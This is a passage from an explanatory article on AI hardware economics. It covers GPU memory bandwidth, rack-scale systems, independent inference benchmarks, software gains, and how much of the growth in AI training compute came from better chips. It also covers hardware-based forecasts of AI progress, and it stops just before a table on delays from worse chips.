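The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth. By the roofline rule, it can generate text for one user 43% faster. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* calls bandwidth arguably the most important improvement in the Blackwell chips.

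Memory bandwidth rose 32-fold from the K20X to the GB200, doubling every 2.4 years. That is much faster than Epoch's trend, probably because Epoch's sample includes cheaper cards with slower memory. The flagships' bit-weighted arithmetic speed grew considerably faster, doubling about every 1.4 years.

Rubin, the newest, has 288 gigabytes of memory, no more than the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that bandwidth usually grows two- to threefold per generation, which would give Rubin 16 to 24 terabytes a second. With its dense FP4 peak of 35,000 trillion operations a second, Rubin would perform between 1,500 and 2,200 operations per byte, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth has stayed roughly the same. The same source reports that memory latency, the delay before requested data starts to arrive, hasn't improved. Such delays dominate once a model produces a token in under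 a millisecond.

### Linking 72 GPUs in a rack

If software divides a model's weights evenly among several GPUs, each GPU reads only its own part, so their memory and bandwidth add up. The 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack together have about 20 terabytes of memory and can read it at 576 terabytes a second.

The GPUs then have to exchange results as the calculation moves through the model, so this works only with fast links. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims software and hardware upgrades allow Blackwell Ultra GB300 to dominate* puts the speed of Nvidia's links at 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU, or 130 for the rack. Each GPU can exchange data with the others at a bit less than a quarter of the speed at which it reads its own memory. The H100's links run at half the GB300's speed, and in a standard server they connect only eight GPUs. Data going to another server usually travels over a slower network.

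Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for DeepSeek's largest model. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs about 850 gigabytes even at 4.25 bits per weight. In a GB300 rack, it takes up about 4% of the memory and leaves the rest for users' caches.

Racks also suit mixture-of-experts models like this one because they have enough memory to serve many users at once. Each token uses about 3% of the parameters, so when 300 users generate text together, an average expert, or block of weights, handles only about nine tokens each time the chip reads it. Giving each expert 300 tokens would take about 10,000 users, far more than a small group of GPUs has memory for. But each token has to travel to the GPU that holds the right expert, and Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* points out that any delay leaves GPUs idle.

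The cloud company CoreWeave tested the effect of larger memory with DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100* reports that the model needed 16 H100s but only four GB300s, and that each GB300 produced tokens six times as fast as each H100. The four GB300s were therefore 1.5 times as fast as the 16 H100s. Wccftech attributes the gain to faster and larger memory, and to less communication between chips because the software split the model into fewer parts.

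Rack systems don't always perform better. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found that the B200 and B300 outperformed their rack versions on MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model needs about 240 gigabytes and fits on two B200s, so it probably gains little from a rack.

### Independent tests in 2026

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a suite of tests that it repeats as chips and software change. Its *About InferenceX* argues that one-off benchmarks go out of date quickly and that companies often submit software written for the benchmark. The table gives July 2026 results from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on a fixed-length test with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

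| Chip | Tokens/s per GPU at 75 tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per GPU at 100 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 255 | 117 |
| Nvidia B300 | 247 | 193 |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 57 |

Raising each user's speed by a third cuts the B200's output by more than half. The B300 is 3% behind the B200 at the lower speed and about 65% ahead at the higher one, so a single ratio would be a poor comparison of the two chips. The best results also came from different software, which accounts for an unknown part of the gaps.

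The gains over older chips are larger. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the GB200 rack delivered up to 55 times the performance of the H100 at 75 tokens a second per user, compared with the 30 times Nvidia had promised.

Memory size can make a large difference to delivered performance. The GB300 has the same bandwidth and links as the GB200, but 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the FP4 speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the largest gain at 27 tokens a second per user. The extra memory allowed an arrangement of the model that did not fit on the GB200. On GLM 5.3, a model less than half the size, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* puts the GB300 only about 17% ahead.

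The other type of test in InferenceX, AgentX, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a long task. An agent's context grows with each step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX* explains that long sessions fill the GPU's memory with cached results, so the software has to move some of them to ordinary memory or disks. Tests with short, separate prompts never require these transfers. On AMD's chips, the transfers were very inefficient until AMD added a missing software function.

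Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking firm, also replays coding sessions. It counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting targets for speed and for the wait before the first token. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports these results:

| | H200 | GB300 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per GPU | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41× |
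| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 | 24× |
| Peak 8-bit speed, trillion operations/s | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5× |

These figures imply that the H200 system drew about 540 watts per GPU and the GB300 system about 940, well below the chips' ratings of 700 and 1,400 watts. Chips that spend much of their time waiting for memory would probably use less than their full power.

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the oldest of the three. Companies submit their own results under common rules and choose which tests to enter. Only Nvidia entered every new test in the April 2026 round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

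Rubin's speedup over GB300 on MLPerf's DeepSeek R1 test is smaller than its specifications suggest. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists 1,183,327 tokens a second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s. That is about 16,400 per Rubin GPU and 9,400 per GB300, which makes Rubin 1.75 times as fast. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) puts Rubin's lead at 95%, perhaps because it compared Rubin with a single GB300 rack. Either way, the speedup is less than the 2.3 times that the two chips' dense FP4 peaks suggest, and much less than the 3.3 times that Rubin's sparse peak suggests. Rubin's software was new, so the gap may shrink.

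In November 2026, MLCommons began publishing results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new test that measures systems under a range of loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user, and 90% of requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 per user, and the wait for the first token rose to 9.2 seconds. Nexithon recommends counting only the requests that meet a buyer's targets for speed and waiting time, a measure called goodput.

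EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a university benchmark that also measures how long agents wait for tools such as web searches, which run on ordinary processors, so a faster GPU doesn't shorten the wait. EPCC found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

### Gains from software on the same chip

Software can improve results on the same chip as much as a new generation of hardware does. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack's output on one DeepSeek R1 test rose by up to 2.7 times in the six months to April 2026, which is more than Rubin's lead over the GB300 in the later round. HardverFokusz.hu reports a further software gain of up to 1.6 times between April and September. New chips usually start with immature software, so gains this fast probably won't continue throughout a chip's life.

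Vendors report larger gains for particular cases. Nvidia claimed that software made the GB200 up to five times faster in four months when users needed quick responses, according to DataCenterNews. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) claims three times the peak output of vLLM, a popular program for running models, on the same B200s. If that is right, the older B200 with new software beats every comparable published GB300 result. doubleAI sells the system that wrote the software, but SemiAnalysis describes a similar result with TileRT, which combines all the steps of generating a token into one continuous GPU program. TileRT reached 500 tokens a second per user on a B200 server, about three times the speed of a GB300 with ordinary software.

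Multi-token prediction is a software technique that raises arithmetic intensity. Small additions to a model guess the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. When the guesses are right, the chip produces several tokens from a single reading of the weights. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this cut the cost of a million tokens on the GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 at 150 tokens a second per user, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The 21-fold saving is probably so large because a GB300 without the technique can serve very few users at that speed.

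Better use of storage also helps. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which a server with eight B300s handled 512 coding sessions. When the server used only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of its prompt processing repeated earlier work. Storing the earlier results on shared flash drives raised output per GPU 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, and the gain presumably depends on having more sessions than the GPUs' memory can hold.

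### Nvidia's claims per megawatt

Nvidia increasingly advertises output per megawatt, because power limits how many chips a data centre can run. In February 2026 it claimed that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times the output per megawatt of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) splits this into ten times the speed per user and five times the output per megawatt. If Nvidia multiplied the two, the 50 combines speed and output, and the claimed gain in output per megawatt alone is fivefold.

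NVIDIA's later claims vary widely with the model. On AgentX, it put the GB300's advantage over the H200 at up to 15 times for one model and up to 80 times for another. Artificial Analysis's figure of 24 times is within that range. The gaps between rival chips of similar age are much smaller. SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5.3 GB300 vs MI355X* reports that, when running GLM 5.3, the GB300 produced 1.3 to 1.8 times as much output per megawatt as AMD's MI355X at three settings, and that AMD's chip was cheaper per token at one of them.

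Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agents' work, at 160 tokens a second per user. Nvidia took the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review the results, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. The claim is consistent with the gain of less than two times in MLPerf, because the ratio of the two chips' output can grow almost without limit as the speed required per user approaches the older chip's maximum. In the 70-billion-parameter example, doubling the GB300's bandwidth allowed 37 times as many users at 110 tokens a second but only 1.06 times as many at 30. Customers who need very fast answers could see something like Nvidia's figure, but most others should expect much less.

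### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has tried to replace peak speed with a measure that accounts for memory and links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much work each chip can do when running models. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index models the same agent workloads on every chip and gives each chip's capacity as a multiple of the GB300's.

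By this measure, one GB300 provides about 25 times the capacity of an H100. Its 8-bit peak is 2.5 times as high, so FLOP/s understates the gain by a factor of ten. Part of the difference comes from the rack. On the index, a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the silicon is the same. That leaves a factor of about 13 for the chip and its memory, which happens to match the simple example at 40 tokens a second.

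Tests of real systems make the index's modelled result plausible. The GB300 delivered 41 times the H200's performance per GPU in Artificial Analysis's test, and six times the H100's in CoreWeave's. The factor of 25 applies to agents, whose long contexts load memory heavily. For training or for reading long prompts, where arithmetic intensity is high, the gain should be much closer to the 2.5-fold increase in peak speed. Peak figures can also overstate the gain, as they did for Rubin in MLPerf.

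The choice of measure also changes how fast the world's supply of AI computing appears to grow. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (doubling every 5.4 months), while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (doubling every 8.7 months). Capacity per unit of computing speed therefore rose by about 77%, as newer chips with more memory and better links made up more of the total. Because the estimate relies on chip sales, it probably leaves out most of the gains from software. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage is probably near if current trends continue, particularly for agents and other work with long contexts.

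## How much of AI's computing growth came from better chips

A model's training compute is the total number of operations that go into training it. Epoch AI found that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, far faster than any chip has improved. On most estimates, better chips account for about a quarter to a third of the growth. Most of the rest came from developers spending more money, on larger numbers of chips and longer training runs. (Better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute, are a separate matter.)

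### Two ways to divide training compute

Physically, training compute is the product of four things:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak used × time

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). Each chip can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the run took about 68 days.

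The other division is by money:

training compute = dollars × operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the Llama run cost about $50 million, counting only the share of the hardware's lifetime that the run used. That works out to 7.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

The two divisions can give very different answers because chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the bit-weighted performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold. If we divide by the number of chips, the full 200-fold gain counts as better hardware, even though buyers paid for part of it through a higher price per chip.

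Performance per dollar can change even when the technology doesn't, because a chip's price includes the seller's profit. A total in dollars also doesn't show whether the money was spent on more chips, more expensive chips or longer runs.

The shares of growth below count doublings, so a factor that quadrupled contributed twice as much as one that doubled.

### What drove the growth in training runs

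Epoch AI broke down the growth in AI computing since 2018 by source, using data on 63 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each chip, it used the speed in the number format used for training, or in the most likely format if the developer hadn't disclosed it.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
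| Length of training run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The share of the chips' peak speed that was used may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 of the models had data on it. The three factors in the table multiply to 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the measured growth of 4.2-fold, because different models lack different data. Starting in 2017 instead raises the estimated growth in speed per chip to about 1.6-fold a year, perhaps because Nvidia introduced its first tensor cores that year.

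Training runs can't keep adding to compute growth by getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that runs for frontier language models will reach that length around 2027. These runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If they stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold.

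For the division by dollars, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives three rates:

- Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI.
- Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.
- Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

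Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5x) by the growth in performance per dollar (1.49x) gives 5.2x, very close to the growth in compute. On these figures, performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the doublings in compute and spending for the other three-quarters.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The growth rates for compute and performance per dollar start three years apart, and the dashboard gives no period or method for the growth in cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that cost has grown more slowly, by 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). If cost had grown at that rate while compute grew fivefold a year, operations per dollar would have doubled every year, much faster than chips alone can explain.

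Comparing training computation and cost for the same two models avoids a mismatch in dates. Epoch AI lists GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ operations and $2 million. It lists Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | Total growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,610× | 4.2× | 100% |
| Cost | 250× | 2.9× | 75% |
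| Operations per dollar | 6.5× | 1.44× | 25% |

Better value again accounts for about a quarter of the growth. But the costs are heavily rounded, and that alone means operations per dollar could have grown by anywhere from 34% to 54% a year. The choice of models affects the result even more. By the same estimates, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra got about three times as many operations per dollar as OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out nine months earlier.

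### How Epoch measured performance per dollar

The 49% comes from Epoch AI's data on 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch added up the bit-weighted performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what they cost in 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

A chip that accounts for half of the quarter's spending makes up half of the average. This average rose from about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion in late 2025. An exponential trend fitted to all 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 over about nine years also works out to 49% a year.

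Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. A chip's specifications don't change after launch, so until buyers switch to a new model, average performance per dollar can rise only through price cuts or a different mix of existing chips. According to Epoch, the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The switch to Blackwell brought a much larger improvement. H100s and H200s accounted for 51% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 1% a year later, when the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%. A dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as one spent on an H100.

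Epoch uses the price outside customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This leaves out the profit Google and Amazon make when they rent the chips to customers. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. An outside customer would probably get much less performance per dollar from the Google and Amazon chips than these figures suggest.

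The pricing makes these chips' performance per dollar look better, but it doesn't seem to inflate the trend. Between the first and last quarters of the data, performance per dollar rose 40% a year for all chips and 46% a year for the Nvidia chips that Epoch lists separately. Growth was slower for all chips partly because chips counted at low prices already made up a large part of sales in early 2023, which raised the starting average.

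The number format has a larger effect. The GB300's roughly 200-fold gain over the P100 is much closer to the ratio for its dense 4-bit speed (177) than for its 8-bit speed (118), which suggests that Epoch counts 4-bit speed. A developer who trains in 8 bits gets only two-thirds of that performance. The figures also use peak speed and the price of the chip alone. Servers, networking and electricity together cost about as much as the chip, so performance per dollar for a whole training system could improve faster or slower than 49% a year.

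### Five hundred AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, made both divisions with the same data, so their periods match. They collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025. Each system was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They estimated growth from the systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running.

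The table gives growth per year. "Fastest format" means the highest speed a system offers at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

| Systems and format | Total speed | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Hardware cost | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 16-bit | 2.54× | 1.60× | 1.60× | 1.92× | 1.36× |
| All, fastest format | 2.55× | 1.46× | 1.77× | 1.76× | 1.51× |
| Companies, 16-bit | 2.69× | 1.82× | 1.50× | 2.06× | 1.33× |
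| Companies, fastest format | 3.00× | 1.83× | 1.65× | 2.05× | 1.47× |

In the first row, better chips account for half of the growth when measured by performance per chip, but only about a third when measured by performance per dollar. The shares differ because the cost of each chip, including its part of the server and network, rose 20% a year. For company systems, which run nearly all the largest training jobs, the shares at 16-bit precision are 40% per chip and 28% per dollar.

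Including shorter number formats raises the growth in speed per dollar to 47–51% a year, close to Epoch AI's 49%, so the two estimates differ mostly because they count different operations. Pilz and colleagues preferred the 16-bit figures because developers weren't widely training in 8 bits when the first chips with 8-bit support came out.

The growth in computing required buying many more chips. The largest system in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, had 27,648 V100s. The largest in 2025, Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 H100s and H200s by March of that year.

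| | Summit | Colossus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 57× |
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2× |
| Speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 990 | 7.9× |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35× |
| Speed per dollar | – | – | 1.6× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× |

Each chip in Colossus is nearly eight times as fast as one in Summit, yet Colossus delivers only 1.6 times as much speed per dollar. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two measures, because Oak Ridge reportedly got a discount of nearly 50% on Summit's GPUs. Still, speed per chip can be a misleading measure of what buyers gain.

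Across the leading systems, power demand roughly doubled each year, while speed per watt rose 34% a year. Better hardware therefore explains about 30% of the growth in computing when measured by power, nearly the same share as when measured by dollars. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, which implies a similar rise in speed per watt of about a third a year.

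Pilz and colleagues estimate that their supercomputer dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They had to estimate most costs from chip prices, and they expect those estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. They also applied the same markup for servers and networking to every system, so their results can't show whether those parts have become better or worse value.

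The study helps explain how training compute grew faster than supercomputer performance. The speed of leading company systems tripled each year in their fastest number format, and training runs became 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 4.2-fold annual growth, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for training compute since 2018.

### Growth in the supply of AI computing

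The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 reached the market in volume and ChatGPT had set off a rush for chips. Growth may have slowed further more recently, though Epoch says this could be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin chips by July 2026.

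The quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimate can also show how much of the new supply came from higher spending. The next table adds them up by year. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which is set to 1.

| Year | Spending on chips, 2025 dollars | Performance per dollar | New capacity, 2023 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 0.88 | 1 |
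| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 2.08 | 11.9 |

In 2024, spending tripled and performance per dollar rose only 23%, so higher spending accounted for about 85% of that year's growth in computing. In 2025, spending rose 63% and performance per dollar rose 91%, so improved performance per dollar accounted for more than half. Over both years together, the improvement accounted for about a third. An estimate for a single year therefore depends heavily on whether a new generation of chips arrived that year.

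Part of the 2025 gain depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, performance per dollar rose 68% instead of 91%, which is still about half of the year's growth. New capacity rose 2.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold, matching Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

More recently, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, increased shipments of them by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 20% faster. The larger number of chips accounted for roughly 70% of the growth in computing power.

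The supply of computing capacity may eventually limit training. If newly sold capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, training compute can grow fivefold a year only if the largest runs double their share of that capacity every year or keep getting longer. The gap between growth in supply and growth in training compute was smaller in the recent past. Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

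### Dally's ten-million-fold comparison

In the 2024 presentation that claimed a 5,000-fold gain per chip, Dally also showed that the compute used to train a leading model had grown by a factor of ten million in 12 years, which roughly matches his rate of 3.8-fold a year. Dividing ten million by 5,000 leaves a factor of 2,000 for everything else, so better chips would seem to explain 53% of the doublings.

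But the 5,000-fold gain counts 4-bit operations and skipped zeros, and it applies to running finished models, whereas the ten-million-fold rise is in training. In 2024, developers mostly trained in 16 bits, with some moving to 8. They also hadn't trained their largest models on the B200, which only began shipping late that year. The table repeats the division with other chips and number formats.

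| Compared with the K20X in FP32 | Gain per chip | Factor left for everything else | Share of growth from faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, FP4, sparse | 5,076× | 2,000× | 53% |
| B200, FP8, dense | 1,270× | 7,900× | 44% |
| B200, 16-bit, dense | 570× | 17,500× | 39% |
| H100, FP8, dense | 500× | 19,900× | 39% |
| H100, 16-bit, dense | 250× | 39,800× | 34% |

The last row is the fairest comparison for 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. In that row, faster chips account for about a third of the growth, and the remaining factor, from additional chips, longer runs and better use of each chip, is 20 times as large as it is with Dally's figures. The chips' share is somewhat higher than Epoch's 27% for the years since 2018, probably because the 12-year period includes the introduction of matrix units and the move to 16 bits.

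Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a similar result over ten years. It attributes a 12-fold gain to more efficient hardware and an eightfold gain to shorter number formats, which multiply to 96-fold. Training compute growing fourfold a year would rise about a million-fold in that time, so better chips again explain about a third of the doublings.

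## Did better hardware decide when AI advanced?

Better chips account for only about a quarter to a third of the growth in AI training compute. They could still have determined when AI advanced, if researchers already knew what to build and were waiting for computers fast enough to run it. People were forecasting AI on this assumption long before neural networks worked well.

### The case that researchers were waiting for hardware

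In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. He started with the retina, which processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point to detect an edge or a movement, so matching the retina would take 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec extrapolated the falling cost of computing and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Nvidia's V100 passed 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second in 2017, roughly when he expected, but it was expensive.

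The best-known example in favour of the hardware argument is AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580s, GPUs made for video games. The basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. Dally says progress in AI is "gated" by hardware, and AlexNet fits this claim well, because the algorithms and a large set of labelled photographs existed before anyone used GPUs fast enough to train such a network on them.

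But the photographs had been available only since 2009, and AlexNet also used some newer training tricks. It could also have been trained on slower hardware. GPUs a tenth as fast would have taken about two months, which is slow but possible. GPUs a hundredth as fast would have taken a year and a half, and researchers usually need many attempts to get a design right. Slow hardware therefore probably ruled out AlexNet in the 1990s, but hardware doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 rather than a few years earlier or later.

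In 2022 Jacob Cannell, whose forecast of chip efficiency appeared earlier, turned the hardware argument into a general rule. Cannell proposed that a system's abilities depend mainly on the total number of operations it performs while learning, whether it is a brain or a neural network:

ability ∝ operations per second × learning time

Cannell estimated this total for a range of animals and AI systems and found that more capable ones generally had higher totals.

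| System | Operations while learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell extrapolated the growth in training compute, expected AI to reach the human level between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance that by 2032 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Better algorithms might be necessary, but Cannell thought a lack of them rarely held AI back, because ideas are easy to come up with and testing them requires expensive training runs.

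The pseudonymous writer porby also argued in 2022 that strong general AI was coming soon and that hardware limits would arrive too late to prevent it. Cannell thought porby underestimated how close chips were to their physical limits, but both thought existing hardware might be enough. Cannell gave a 95% chance that training performance per dollar would rise tenfold within 20 years and a 65% chance that it would rise a hundredfold, and porby agreed. If training performance per dollar keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it will rise tenfold in 5.8 years and a hundredfold in 11.5.

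### What a comparison with the brain can't settle

Estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of up to ten million. Moravec put it at 10¹⁴ operations a second. Cannell's estimate of the total computation in 30 years of human learning works out to about 10¹⁶ a second. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain's speed at 10²⁰ to 10²¹. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would take 46 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest, so the choice of estimate can shift a forecast by decades.

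Knowing the brain's speed also wouldn't reveal how much training an artificial network needs. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than the trillions of tokens in a language model's training data, and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Cannell's measure tries to solve this by counting all the operations during learning, and recent models allow a test of it. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, nearly four times Cannell's total for a human, and training Grok 4 took 50 times the human total in 2025, but neither model could do everything a person can.

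Cannell's list also includes exceptions. VPT, an AI that plays the video game *Minecraft*, used more than twice as many operations as a raven, but Cannell ranked its intelligence between a cat's and a raven's. The computer network that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed 5,000 times as many operations as a human brain, but it learned nothing and is at the bottom of the list. Later AI systems had both better algorithms and more compute, so this kind of ranking can't show which made them more capable.

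Forecasts based on the brain can also be too late. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which used the brain as its reference point, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra underestimated how quickly software would improve.

### How much better algorithms have helped

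Software progress in AI usually means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If training a model takes 100 units of compute one year and training an equally good one takes 20 the next, software has improved fivefold.

Epoch AI collected estimates of the yearly rate for language models, including two by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

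| Estimate | Improvement per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. Even if software improved only twofold each year, it would outpace the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar. If it improved tenfold, it would double nearly six times as often as performance per dollar.

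Software also improved quickly after AlexNet. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a 38-fold reduction over seven years. With the methods of 2019, the Toronto researchers could have trained an equally good network on their two GPUs in about three and a half hours. If GPU speed doubles every two years, hardware about ten years older would have been enough with the same methods. In the early 2000s, either faster chips or better algorithms could therefore have brought the date forward.

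But the effects of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With 10¹⁵ training operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 3 × 10¹⁶, it was 26 times as efficient, and extrapolating to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000. The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ operations, so this is a very long extrapolation. If it is even roughly right, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from using a few good ideas with more and more compute.

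This supports part of Cannell's argument. Researchers also need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work, because many improvements that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. But that makes total compute important, whether it comes from better chips or higher spending.

Better data is the other likely source of software progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use existing models to write some of it. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Someone has to train the large model first, so a developer at the frontier can't use this method as freely as one who is catching up.

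### How long worse chips would have delayed AI

Suppose every AI chip had always been ten times worse, doing a tenth as many operations per dollar. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it makes up a shortfall of ten times after t years, where gᵗ = 10. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

delay = ln 10 / ln g

For a shortfall of a hundred times, replace 10 with 100, which doubles the delay. The table gives both for four growth rates.

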